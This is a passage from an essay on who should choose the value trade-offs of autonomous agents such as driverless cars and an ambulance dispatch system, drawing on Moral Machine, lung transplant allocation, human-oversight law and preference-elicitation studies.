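Designers can infer the rule from many people's answers instead of writing it themselves. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare when a fatal crash was unavoidable. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, though their strength varied between regions.

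A self-driving car may face a crash that no survey covered. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used answers from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a system for such cases. They fitted a model of each person's preferences, combined the models into one summary and used it to predict the result of a vote on any new dilemma. Because the models are fitted and combined beforehand, the system can decide in an instant. This approach became known as virtual democracy. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) applied it in *WeBuildAI*, in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of a food charity built models that voted on where donated food should go.

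The voting rule then settles part of the trade-off. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) favour the Borda count because errors in predicting individual votes rarely change its result. Under this rule, each vote gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose 55% of residents put a weight of 0.8 on lives, the other 45% put a weight of 0.2, and their models vote on the ambulance policies.

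| Policy | Points when A, B and C are on the ballot | Points when D is added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 165 |
| B | 100 | 200 |
| C | 90 | 135 |
| D | – | 100 |

A wins the first vote and B wins the second, although nobody's preferences have changed and D is worse than B on both objectives. D helps B because each group ranks both B and D above the other group's favourite. An engineer who leaves dominated policies on the ballot could therefore accidentally change the outcome, so the council would have to check the list of options as well as the votes.

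A public's answers can also conflict with the law. In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on automated driving rejected any distinction between potential victims by age or other personal features, which rules out the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing the young. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023), the commission's report paved the way for Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act, which gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. The act does not specify whether a car should sacrifice one person to save several, and Kirchmair writes of its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

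### A policy for each group

A single vote can hide deep disagreement. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) keep the disagreement visible by grouping people with similar priorities and training one policy for each group.

The method assumes that members of a society largely agree on what a value means but differ on how much it matters. It shows each person pairs of recorded behaviours and asks which one better promotes a particular value, such as safety, and which one they prefer overall. It uses everyone's answers to the first question to train a shared reward for each value, and each person's answers to the second to infer how much weight they give each value.

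The system then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their answers and adjusting the groups' weights and the shared rewards to fit the answers better. Meanwhile, the agent learns policies for the current groups, and people compare new recordings of what it has learned. The researchers look for groups that represent their members accurately but also differ from one another, because giving each person a separate group would be accurate without summarising anything.

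Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 simulated people weighed professional conduct against saving lives at all costs, with five different sets of weights among them. The system found four or five groups, whose weights reproduced about 97% of each member's comparisons on average, against 92% for an earlier method. In a driving task with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups and reproduced 91% of comparisons, against 89% for the earlier method. Some groups had different weights that led to the same policy. In the firefighting task, fewer than half of the groups' weights led to a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, though most came close.

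The simulated people fitted the method's main assumption because the researchers gave them all the same understanding of each value. Real residents may disagree about whether fair cover means equal response times or equal survival rates, and the system would then average both ideas into one reward. The groups' preferences are also weighted sums, so residents who judge the ambulance service by its lower score would be placed in a group whose policy is A or C.

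Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not combine the groups into one decision, which they present as a difference from earlier work that merges everyone's values. An ambulance service would still need a single decision. But the council would learn how many residents support each policy, which a single set of average weights would not show.

### Letting the user set it once

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control that lets the passenger of a driverless car decide whose life it should prioritize if a crash becomes unavoidable. The altruistic setting puts other people's lives first, the egoistic setting puts the passenger's life first, and the impartial setting gives them equal importance. The passenger chooses before the journey, and might change the setting when a child is on board.

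Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. If the knob gives the passenger's life a weight of $x$, a third party's life has a weight of $1-x$, and the car compares the weighted risks. Suppose that swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and that driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. At $x = 0.6$, the totals are:

- Swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
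- Driving on: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7, driving on would total 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial setting would still make it swerve. In the original case, the decision flips between $x = 0.64$ and $x = 0.65$, and few passengers could say which side of that threshold they meant to be on.

The main argument for the knob is legal. A human driver who stays on course to avoid sudden death, killing pedestrians, may escape punishment because the law in many countries excuses acts of necessity. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the excuse would apply to a programmer who makes the same choice in advance and is in no danger. They think it may cover the passenger, whose own life is at stake, though the passenger might still have to pay damages and higher insurance premiums. They would have the car minimise deaths, whatever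 the knob's setting, when the passenger is not at risk.

They also expect problems with the alternatives. If manufacturers chose the setting, they would be under market pressure to favour car buyers. If the law imposed an impartial setting, many people might refuse to use driverless cars, and the safety benefits would be lost. They cite three online surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran in June 2015, in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. The surveys asked about imaginary cars, so they are weak evidence of what people would buy.

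The philosopher Patrick Lin (2014) had already criticized adjustable ethics settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, arguing that harm resulting from them may count as premeditated. This is a serious problem for the legal argument because necessity, as Contissa and colleagues describe it, requires a present danger, and there is none when the owner adjusts the knob before driving. For necessity to apply, a court would have to accept that the later danger excuses the earlier choice.

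Another objection is that owners can each choose a sensible setting and all end up worse off. Suppose the egoistic setting lowers a passenger's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but raises the risk to people outside the car by 2 in a million. Each owner is safer choosing it, whatever others do. But if everyone chooses it, people who spend time both in cars and on foot face a net increase in risk of 1 in a million. A mandatory impartial setting would avoid this, so some critics of the knob think the law should impose one. Pedestrians can also object that owners' choices affect their risk without their having a say.

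*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and defends having none. Yet how a car without an ethics setting brakes or steers in an unavoidable crash still affects who gets hurt. The engineers who write its collision-avoidance software would then decide part of the trade-off without anyone having discussed it as a moral choice.

### How long a question takes

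AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a car that meets a dog on a suburban road and has a fraction of a second to choose between swerving towards oncoming traffic, hitting a roadside barrier and injuring the dog. The car can't consult a person in that time, because people need much longer just to take the wheel.

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres a second, so it reaches a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead in 1.8 seconds. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from an automated car and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

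Answering a preference query usually takes even longer. When Adikari and colleagues compared pairs of short videos for their own system, an answer took up to 9 seconds on average. At that speed, answering the 25 queries that MORAL used in its simulated worlds would take almost four minutes.

| Event | Time | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The car reaches a pedestrian 25 metres ahead | 1.8 seconds | 25 m |
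| An average driver takes over | 2.7 seconds | 38 m |
| The slowest driver takes over without an emergency | 25.7 seconds | 357 m |
| A person compares two short videos | 9 seconds | 125 m |
| A person answers 25 such queries | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 3.1 km |

Take-over times measure how quickly someone grips the wheel or presses a pedal, which a driver may do before understanding the situation. The 9 seconds also include no moral reflection, because Adikari and colleagues compared only fast running with calm running. A better screen or a more alert passenger might save a second or two, but that would not leave time to weigh one life against another.

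The comparison applies only to emergencies. Much of how a car distributes risk depends on its earlier driving, such as how fast it passes a school or how much room it gives a cyclist. These choices recur on every journey, and a city or a car owner has years to discuss them.

### Three reasons for not asking

Lack of time is only one reason an agent might have to act alone, and the remedy depends on the reason. In a crash, there is no time to ask anyone, so a rule has to be set beforehand.

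An agent may also face too many decisions to ask about them all, even if each one leaves time for a question. Suppose the ambulance agent reconsiders the position of 20 idle vehicles every five minutes. That makes 5,760 decisions a day, and a dispatcher who spent 9 seconds on each would need more than 14 hours. The service can avoid fixing everything in advance if it reuses answers across similar situations or lets the agent act alone above a minimum standard, as Chaput's system does, and asks the dispatcher only about the rest.

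Sometimes there is time to ask about a single decision, but nobody competent is present. A driverless taxi, for example, may be carrying a sleeping passenger, a child or nobody. A fixed rule would work, but a qualified person elsewhere might be able to decide instead. The German act requires cars without a driver to have a human technical supervisor. If the car has stopped because it cannot continue within the traffic rules, the supervisor can approve a manoeuvre remotely. In a crash, when the car cannot wait, the same law relies on fixed principles.

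People who object that there is no time to ask are often thinking of a crash. This objection does not apply to a stationary taxi, or to an ambulance service deciding where to park its vehicles for the night.

### Consulting people about the policy

Those who want people to decide can reply that people other than the designers can choose a fixed rule. They can choose a policy slowly and carefully, and the agent can then apply it quickly, as in the liver-allocation study. On this view, it matters who chose the rule and how, but not whether a person was present when the agent applied it. Who is entitled to choose the rule is a separate question.

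One problem with choosing a policy in advance, rather than judging each case, is that the policy may meet situations nobody foresaw. Suppose the council picks B after studying simulations of ordinary nights, and a flood then cuts the city in two. B's even split of the fleet may leave most vehicles on the wrong side of the water, and the council never considered whether it would still want that balance in a flood. AIhub's article proposes a framework called Value-Aligned Operational Design Domains. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, and the framework adds a ranking of stakeholders' values and rules for handing over control in particular contexts. The ambulance service could similarly specify that B applies only while the main bridges are open. This would help with floods that somebody anticipated, but in any other flood the agent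 would have to recognize the problem in time to hand over control.

People also change their minds, and how easily the agent can be updated depends on how the rule is stored. A passenger can turn a knob before the next journey, but an agent trained on a single embedded reward would need a new weight and retraining. In virtual democracy, the models keep voting according to people's original answers, even if those people have since changed their views or moved away. The service could collect new answers every few years, but between rounds the agent would be acting on consent that some people might no longer give.

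Accountability is harder to judge. If a dispatcher holds back an ambulance and a patient dies, the family can ask the dispatcher why. If the agent does so under policy B, the council can explain why it preferred B to A, but it made no decision about this patient. The engineers can explain how they defined cover, but they did not choose the policy. The family may not find anyone who judged that the policy was right in this case. A published rule does make it easier to establish whether the service followed its own policy, because investigators can compare the rule with what the agent did, whereas a dispatcher's memory of a hectic night may be unreliable.

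The service could recover part of what it loses by reviewing individual decisions afterwards. Each month, the council could look at a sample of cases, including those from the worst nights and those in which the agent nearly chose differently, and say whether it would have wanted the same outcome. Members would have time to think about each act, and could revise the policy if they kept disagreeing with it. Waiting for a review would be acceptable when positioning idle vehicles, where a mistake usually loses some minutes of cover. It would be much harder to accept for decisions made in a crash, because someone may have died in the first case that prompts a revision.

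## Whether a human choice makes the outcome legitimate

When a patient dies because the agent kept an ambulance in reserve, the council can tell the family that people chose policy B. Supporters of decision support value that answer highly. Stated carefully, their claim is that a trade-off is legitimate if someone entitled to decide for the people affected chose it with a fair picture of what was achievable. Human approval alone does not show that the person was entitled to decide or had a fair picture of the options.

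### Legitimacy, accountability and explainability

A choice is legitimate when the chooser is entitled to decide for those it affects. Someone is accountable for the choice when others can demand reasons from them and make them face consequences, such as losing an election or a licence. The choice is explainable when somebody can state the trade-off, for example that the service gave up four points on lives to gain three on cover by choosing B over A.

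A decision can be transparent, legitimate or accountable without being all three. If an engineer selects option B and publishes a clear memo, everyone can see the trade-off, but nobody gave the engineer the right to make it. If residents choose B in a secret ballot, the choice has a strong claim to legitimacy, but no voter owes the affected family a reason. If a council picks B behind closed doors, it was entitled to choose and may lose the next election, but the family still doesn't know what it gave up or why.

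### What separate scores make possible

Mannion, Heintz and colleagues argue in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* that writing an agent's results as a value vector, with one value for each objective, makes its decisions easier to explain and oversee. The agent can report what it expected on each objective and which preferences it applied, so an overseer can check its predictions and its preferences separately.

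Mannion and colleagues also want to separate facts from values in the rewards themselves. A designer has no good basis for deciding whether the penalty for hitting street furniture should be 10, 100 or 1,000,000 points. They suggest that the agent record only whether an event happened, as a 1 or a 0, and that a separate process settle how desirable the event is. In the ambulance service, engineers would record whether a vehicle reached each cardiac arrest in time, and the council would decide how much that counts. The family could then ask the engineers about the record and the council about the weight it was given.

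This is a good argument for explainability and a partial one for accountability, since people can hardly demand reasons for a trade-off that nobody can see. It does little to establish legitimacy. Mannion and colleagues say that the preferences come from the system designer or the end user. In an ambulance service, these are the engineer and the dispatcher, not the patient. A customer who sets how closely a car passes cyclists is deciding for strangers, whereas setting its comfort level mostly affects the customer. The objection to engineers tuning a reward by hand also applies to an engineer who picks a policy from a complete Pareto front, because seeing all the options does not entitle anyone to choose among them.

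### How the United States weighted lung transplants

The allocation of donor lungs in the United States is an unusually well-documented test, because officials consulted the public, computed the trade-offs and let a committee choose. According to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, 3,710 new candidates joined the waiting list in 2024, and surgeons transplanted 3,340 donor lungs.

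The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules within limits set by federal law, and volunteers from hospitals and patient groups sit on its committees. Its lung committee wanted to replace the old rules with a composite allocation score, a weighted sum of six attributes: how long patients would survive without a transplant, how long they would survive with one, biological features that make matching donors rare, being a child, having donated an organ, and placement efficiency, which depends on how far the lung must travel.

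From August to October 2020, the network ran a public exercise in which people compared the attributes two at a time, which produced a weight for each. OPTN (2020) reports in the committee's minutes that nearly 200 people took part. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% and patients 31%. About ten of the 57 patients (17%) were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff told the committee that informed participation mattered more than a large sample. That is a fair defence of the quality of the answers, but it does not make them representative.

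The exercise did show that the old rules were far from the stated priorities of both the committee and the public. Analysts estimated that placement efficiency carried 81% of the weight in the existing policy, while the committee's answers gave it 9% and the public's 10%. The committee and the public also disagreed about how to weigh medical urgency against survival after a transplant. The committee put about 75% on urgency, while several public groups split the weight about equally. Staff asked members to work out why someone might hold the opposite view and, according to OPTN (2020), used "exchange rates" to show how a weight would affect allocation in practice.

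Analysts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the nonprofit that ran the network then computed the trade-offs. *Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022) presents the general method as a tool that lets stakeholders explore policy outcomes whatever their technical expertise. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for lungs. Committees had usually picked weights, simulated the results and revised the weights if they disliked the results. The new dashboard let users set the outcomes they wanted, and an algorithm looked for weights that would produce them.

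The simulation was slow, so the team ran it for a random sample of weights and fitted simple formulas that predicted every outcome from the six weights. An optimiser could then search the formulas in seconds. In one example, the user asked for the fewest deaths, a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles and a transplant rate for young children no lower than before. The resulting weights cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

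For the main trade-off curve, the team found the fewest waiting-list deaths achievable at each limit on distance without widening gaps in transplant rates between age groups, sexes, heights and blood groups. The curve bent where placement efficiency had a weight of about 10%. At lower weights, lungs travelled further but few extra patients survived, and at higher weights deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10%, the network's board approved the score, and it took effect on 9 March 2023.

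According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the final score gave waiting-list survival and post-transplant outcomes 25% each. Several public groups had favored the same balance in 2020, while the committee's first answers were far from it. The committee may have had other reasons for changing its position, but this shift is the best sign that the consultation mattered.

The committee had less freedom than it appears from the dashboard. The simulator replayed records from 2009 to 2011, and the rule that no gap could widen excluded some policies before anyone saw the curve. The committee also picked the weight that the analysts had highlighted, which could reflect either careful judgment or deference.

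### What happened after adoption

The early results were good. HealthDay's *Use of Composite Allocation Score for Lung Transplant Wait List Improves Outcomes* (2025) reports that Raddawi and colleagues at Columbia University compared the score's first year with two earlier periods and found substantially better outcomes for people on the waiting list. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, describes higher transplant rates and lower waiting-list mortality in early national and multicentre analyses. Comparing periods cannot separate the score's effect from other changes in transplant medicine, but the results moved in the direction the simulations predicted.

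The score also increased the number of transplant centres on each donor's ranked list by half, according to OPTN (2025). This effect is not among the outcomes Papalexopoulos and colleagues name. Centres have an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient, so working through the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, by one committee member's calculation. Some of the organisations that recover and place organs departed from the list, a practice called allocation out of sequence. About 15% of lungs were allocated this way in 2024, so the trade-off the committee had chosen did not determine where they went.

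There is a case for some of this skipping, since organs are wasted if allocation takes too long. Ladin and Kulkarni, in *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making*, recognise the tension between keeping to national rankings and deciding quickly enough. But the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, found that out-of-sequence allocation had risen alongside the new score. In October 2025 the board told the lung committee to propose changes.

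On 17 November the committee considered three new ways of scoring distance, two of which gave placement efficiency more weight. According to OPTN (2025), all twelve voting members recommended no change until they had monitored the system for longer. Out-of-sequence allocation was already falling, and the simulations suggested slightly worse access for children and short patients. The vice chair then asked for a fallback in case the board insisted on acting. Nine members chose a weight of 15% with a steeper penalty for distance, and three abstained.

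Three days later the board adopted the 15% weight as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. Every other part of the score shrank by one eighteenth, so waiting-list survival, for example, fell from 25% to 23.6111%. The committee had unanimously expressed discomfort with any change (OPTN, 2025).

The board had some grounds for its position. A representative of the federal agency had told the committee that out-of-sequence allocation had affected about 90% of waiting patients and exposed the network to lawsuits, and that the predicted change in mortality was small. At 15%, the simulated increase in deaths stayed within the margin of error. The committee worried that, because waiting-list deaths are infrequent, real harm would take a long time to show up in the figures.

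The board also had the authority to decide, so its choice has a reasonable claim to legitimacy on the definition above. Its accountability is much weaker. The public could comment only after the vote. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote in February to ask for clarification. The foundation says it received an acknowledgement but no answer, and resubmitted the letter through a formal channel. The change took effect in May 2026, almost six months after the emergency vote, so there would have been time to consult people first.

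Shortly before comments closed in July, the Lung Transplant Foundation reported that nearly 350 people had submitted comments through its platform, and it hoped to pass 500. LifeLink of Florida, an organ procurement organisation whose director is also listed as a board member at the November meeting, accepted the board's right to decide but asked it to explain why it had departed from its expert committee. The OPTN proposal gives shorter journeys and better compliance as reasons for the change, but gives no reason for overruling the committee. Under the emergency rule, the change expires a year after taking effect unless the board adopts it permanently.

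These critics all had an explanation of the trade-off. The score is a weighted sum, and anyone can read the weights to four decimal places. Patients knew what trade-off the board had made and still wanted reasons for it and a say in the decision.

### One front and several choosers

The committee and the board reached different answers from the same simulations because the committee gave more weight to the risk of extra deaths, while the board gave more weight to having a list that people would follow. No further computation could have settled which of them should prevail. A Pareto front rules out options that nobody has reason to want, but it does not determine whose choice among the rest should count.

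The same difficulty arises among the people affected. In the 2020 exercise, organ procurement staff ranked placement efficiency and earlier living donation higher than other groups did. If the network had counted every participant equally, hospital staff would have been the largest bloc.

Vamplew and colleagues describe how to build such disagreements into the calculation. The objectives have to include everything that any stakeholder considers relevant. Each stakeholder $i$ has a utility function $u_i$, and a welfare function combines the results. One candidate is the generalised Gini function, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, written $u^{\uparrow}$, and gives the lowest the largest weight:

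$$\text{GGF}_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_i^{\uparrow}(\mathbf{v})$$

Nash social welfare, another way to combine utilities, multiplies the $n$ utilities together and takes the $n$-th root. Suppose that people in the centre put a weight of 0.8 on lives and people in the outskirts put 0.2, and that the Gini function gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever group is worse off and 0.3 to the other.

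| Policy | Utility in the centre | Utility in the outskirts | Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.66 | 5.08 |
| B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| C | 3.4 | 7.6 | 4.66 | 5.08 |

The Gini function ranks B first, while Nash welfare ties A and C for first. B also loses under the Gini function if the weight on the worse-off group drops below about 0.62. Both functions reflect respectable ideas of fairness, so whoever picks the function settles the dispute between the districts, probably without most residents noticing.

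If the groups control their own vehicles, there may be no stable outcome. *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System* (Rădulescu, 2024) considers agents with different utility functions whose actions affect one another. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. When the agents judge average results by non-linear rules, an equilibrium may not exist, and strongly opposed preferences can then prevent a settlement unless the parties negotiate or sign agreements. Two district fleets might keep reacting to each other's moves indefinitely. Rădulescu notes that parties who share the same results can still use a common set of policies, but they have to agree on how to select from it. They could do so by a vote on everyone's modelled preferences or through an elected council.

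### Taking the blame without having control

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame and so protect the system, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where automation normally did the work. They received much of the blame, although the design of the automation had shaped what they could see and do.

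An agent that hands back dilemmas could put a dispatcher in the same position. It might report at three in the morning that no option meets the council's standards and offer A, B and C. The dispatcher picks one within seconds, someone dies, and an inquiry finds that a human made the decision. The inquiry may never ask why the agent had only poor options or who set the standards. The same can happen to a committee. Its members first voted against any change, but if deaths on the lung waiting list rise, the board could point to their later vote of nine to none for the 15% weight.

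Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from evidence about how people perform. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. They tend to defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse. Green also objects that such policies make flawed algorithms seem legitimate, because agencies and vendors can say that a human has the last word.

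The best reply is that choosing a policy is a different task from supervising a machine. Much of Green's evidence concerns people who check predictions about individuals, such as a judge who sees a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The prediction is right or wrong, and the judge is bad at telling which. A council choosing among A, B and C supplies a priority that the computer does not have, and it can take weeks to decide, whereas Elish's pilots had minutes. Both objections are therefore stronger against asking people to decide in the middle of operations than against asking them to choose a policy beforehand.

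The reply is incomplete because the council also has to trust the scores. The Belgian lockdown policies that looked good only because the simulation ended too early would have misled a minister in the way Green describes. Green's remedy suits this case better than a more watchful human would. Under it, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public or its representatives would review that justification before adoption.

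### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The act lists dispatching emergency services and prioritizing calls as high-risk uses, so the article would cover the ambulance agent. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. A separate article requires the service using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

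As adopted in 2024, the act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Unless that amendment has become law, the duties already apply to ambulance dispatch.

Article 14 gives the overseer some protection against becoming a crumple zone, since it requires real means of intervening. Green's criticism still applies, because warning overseers about over-reliance may not reduce it. The article also does not regulate who chooses the original trade-off. If an engineer fixed the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 without asking anyone, the system could still comply, as long as a trained dispatcher could override it. The right to set the system's priorities has to come from elsewhere, such as the law that makes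 the council responsible for the ambulance service.

### What would make the choice a real one

Whoever makes the choice needs enough time. The lung committee spent several meetings in 2020 going through the public's comparisons one pair at a time. In November 2025 it had only a few weeks, and according to the OPTN summary, the short timetable limited the modelling. An ambulance council needs enough time to ask for another simulation and wait for the result.

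The council also needs alternatives that differ in ways it cares about. Three distance scales that all favour nearby hospitals give members a narrower choice than a dashboard on which they can set their own targets. A council that sees only A and C has a choice, but not the one many of its residents would want it to have.

The power to refuse is harder to provide. The lung committee refused, but its refusal did not bind the board. That is defensible where the higher body has the better claim to decide, and an advisory committee has no right to a veto. The vice chair's request for a fallback was also defensible, since a board that was going to act anyway would do better with expert advice. But the request led to a recorded vote in favour of a policy that no voting member had recommended. A council in that position could protect itself by stating its refusal and its fallback in a single resolution,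 so that nobody could quote the fallback without the refusal.

Finally, there has to be a record of the options, their scores, the rejected alternatives, the votes and the reasons. Patient groups could challenge the board because the network publishes its minutes, which show the committee's advice and the vote that overrode it. For the ambulance service, the record should also name whoever defined "cover", since that definition affected which option was chosen. A family could then question the council and the engineers as well as the dispatcher on duty that night.

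An engineer could have all of this and still not be entitled to choose for the city. The people affected need a say in the decision, through a vote, a representative or a chance to object before the policy takes effect. In the lung exercise, people waiting for a transplant had the most at stake, and about ten of the nearly 200 participants were transplant candidates or their relatives.

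## How much effort the questions demand

Giving people a say takes time. The lung committee spent several meetings on 15 pairs of attributes. An agent with more objectives, or one that asks more often, could take far more time. If the work becomes too heavy, councillors may leave it to their staff or accept the first option on the list, and somebody else will in effect have made the choice.

### Where the work comes from

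An option stays on the Pareto front unless another option dominates it, so each added objective can keep options there that would otherwise be dominated. For example, if the council added an objective for how well crews know every district, D might return to the list, because it keeps moving idle vehicles around and so could beat B on that objective.

Osika and colleagues warn that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming, and their survey estimated that the list would have hundreds of options for five. If there were 300 options and the council always compared its current favourite with the next one, it would need 299 comparisons. At 9 seconds each, the time Adikari and colleagues took for each pair of videos, this would take about 45 minutes without a break.

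Charts help less as the number of options or objectives grows. One common chart has an axis for each objective and a line for each option, and the lines become hard to tell apart when there are many options. Another uses a separate plot for every pair of objectives, so 4 objectives need 6 plots and 11 need 55.

Each option also takes work to understand. In one of the survey's examples, the release of water from four reservoirs on the Nile, a single option consists of 960 decisions, one for each reservoir every month for 20 years. A minister can read its scores in seconds but would need much longer to find out what it means for farmers in a run of dry years. When questions arrive while the agent is working, people also have to fit them around their other duties. Chaput had to define 42 contexts in the smart-grid test, and a dispatcher would have to do that between emergency calls.

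### Pairs, rankings and clusters

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, argued that researchers had concentrated on computing the options and neglected the step in which a person picks one. Their system fits a Gaussian process to the person's answers and uses it to choose the next option to show. They compared three ways of asking:

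- **Pairs:** the person chooses between two options, and the winner meets a new option in the next question.
- **Ranking:** the person puts each new option in its place in a growing list.
- **Clusters:** the person names the best option and sorts the others into better and worse groups.

Ranking gets more information out of the same options. If the council prefers C to A and then C to B, those answers don't show how A compares with B, but a ranking of all three would. The system also assumes that people want more of each objective, so it adds some answers itself, recording that every option beats an imaginary one with the worst score on everything and loses to an imaginary one with the best. In tests with simulated people, these added answers improved the results, and ranking led to better options than pairwise comparison did after the same number of questions.

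The online study with real people gave less clear results. Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants searched 50 randomly generated job offers, which differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. They had one minute for each way of asking. On average they answered about 15 questions when comparing pairs, but 8 to 10 when ranking or clustering. All three ways led to similarly good jobs. Participants complained slightly more often about the effort of ranking, and they felt best understood when comparing pairs. Yet ranking was their most frequent first choice for a real decision tool, and clustering was the least popular.

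These participants looked for jobs on behalf of an imaginary job-seeker, after reading a short description of what that person valued. This let the researchers score the results, but it also spared participants the work of forming their own priorities.

The second test was a real decision for Amsterdam. The researchers simulated two hours of rush hour in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings of the traffic controls. Eleven objectives measured delays and queues in different directions and for different kinds of traffic. Removing the dominated settings left 75. Two municipal experts searched these once by comparing pairs and once by ranking, and stopped each time when they were satisfied.

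| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairs | Ranking |
| Pairs | 22 queries in 4 min 6 s | 20 queries in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking | 8 queries in 1 min 43 s | 12 queries in 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking. They arrived at the same setting when they ranked and at different settings when they compared pairs, so at least one of them must have chosen differently under the two methods.

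Two experts are enough to show that busy professionals can complete such a search in minutes and find it useful, but not that ranking is more reliable. Each expert spent longer on whichever method came first, so familiarity with the options may have mattered more than the type of question. The agreement could also be luck, and nobody could check which setting suited the experts best because their true preferences were unknown. Fifty responses can reveal a strong preference for one method, but these came from people who had one minute to choose a job for someone else.

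*Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (2025), a larger study from Munich, asked people to imagine having a severe, progressive disease with three possible treatments. Of the 258 people who started the online questionnaire, 123 finished it and rated five ways of stating their preferences. They liked PAPRIKA best, in which people choose between two treatments that differ in two respects, such as a more effective monthly infusion and a less effective daily pill. Participants found it least complex to divide 100 points among the treatments' features or to name the most and least important feature, but they rated these two methods worst on everything else, including how well they could express what they wanted. The study measured opinions of the methods, not the quality of the resulting choices, and 60% of those who finished had a university degree. Still, like the job study,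 it suggests that people do not simply prefer the easiest questions.

### How few questions could be enough

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many comparisons are enough to find a policy close to a person's favourite. It assumes that the person judges each policy by a weighted sum of its scores on the objectives, and that the agent already knows how its environment works. It also assumes that the person answers correctly whenever two policies differ by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, and otherwise reports being unable to tell them apart. The method needs a do-nothing policy that scores zero on every objective.

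Suppose the council's weight on lives is 0.4, which the system does not know, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The method first asks the council to compare the best policy for each objective, here A and C. The council prefers C, which totals 6.2 to A's 4.8, but its answer does not show how much better C is. To measure this, the method weakens C by mixing it with doing nothing, until the council cannot say whether the mixture or A is better.

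| Share of the time that C runs | Total for the mixture | Total for A | Council's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.10 | 4.80 | A |
| 0.75 | 4.65 | 4.80 | A |
| 0.875 | 5.43 | 4.80 | The mixture |
| 0.8125 | 5.04 | 4.80 | The mixture |
| 0.78125 | 4.84 | 4.80 | Cannot tell |

So A is worth about 0.78 times as much as C. With $w$ as the weight on lives, this means that $2 + 7w \approx 0.78\,(9 - 7w)$, which gives $w \approx 0.40$. The council has answered six questions. Each question in the table halves the range still in doubt, so extra precision is cheap. With $k$ objectives, the method repeats the search for up to $k-1$ policies, and the total number of comparisons grows no faster than

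$$k \log(k/\epsilon)$$

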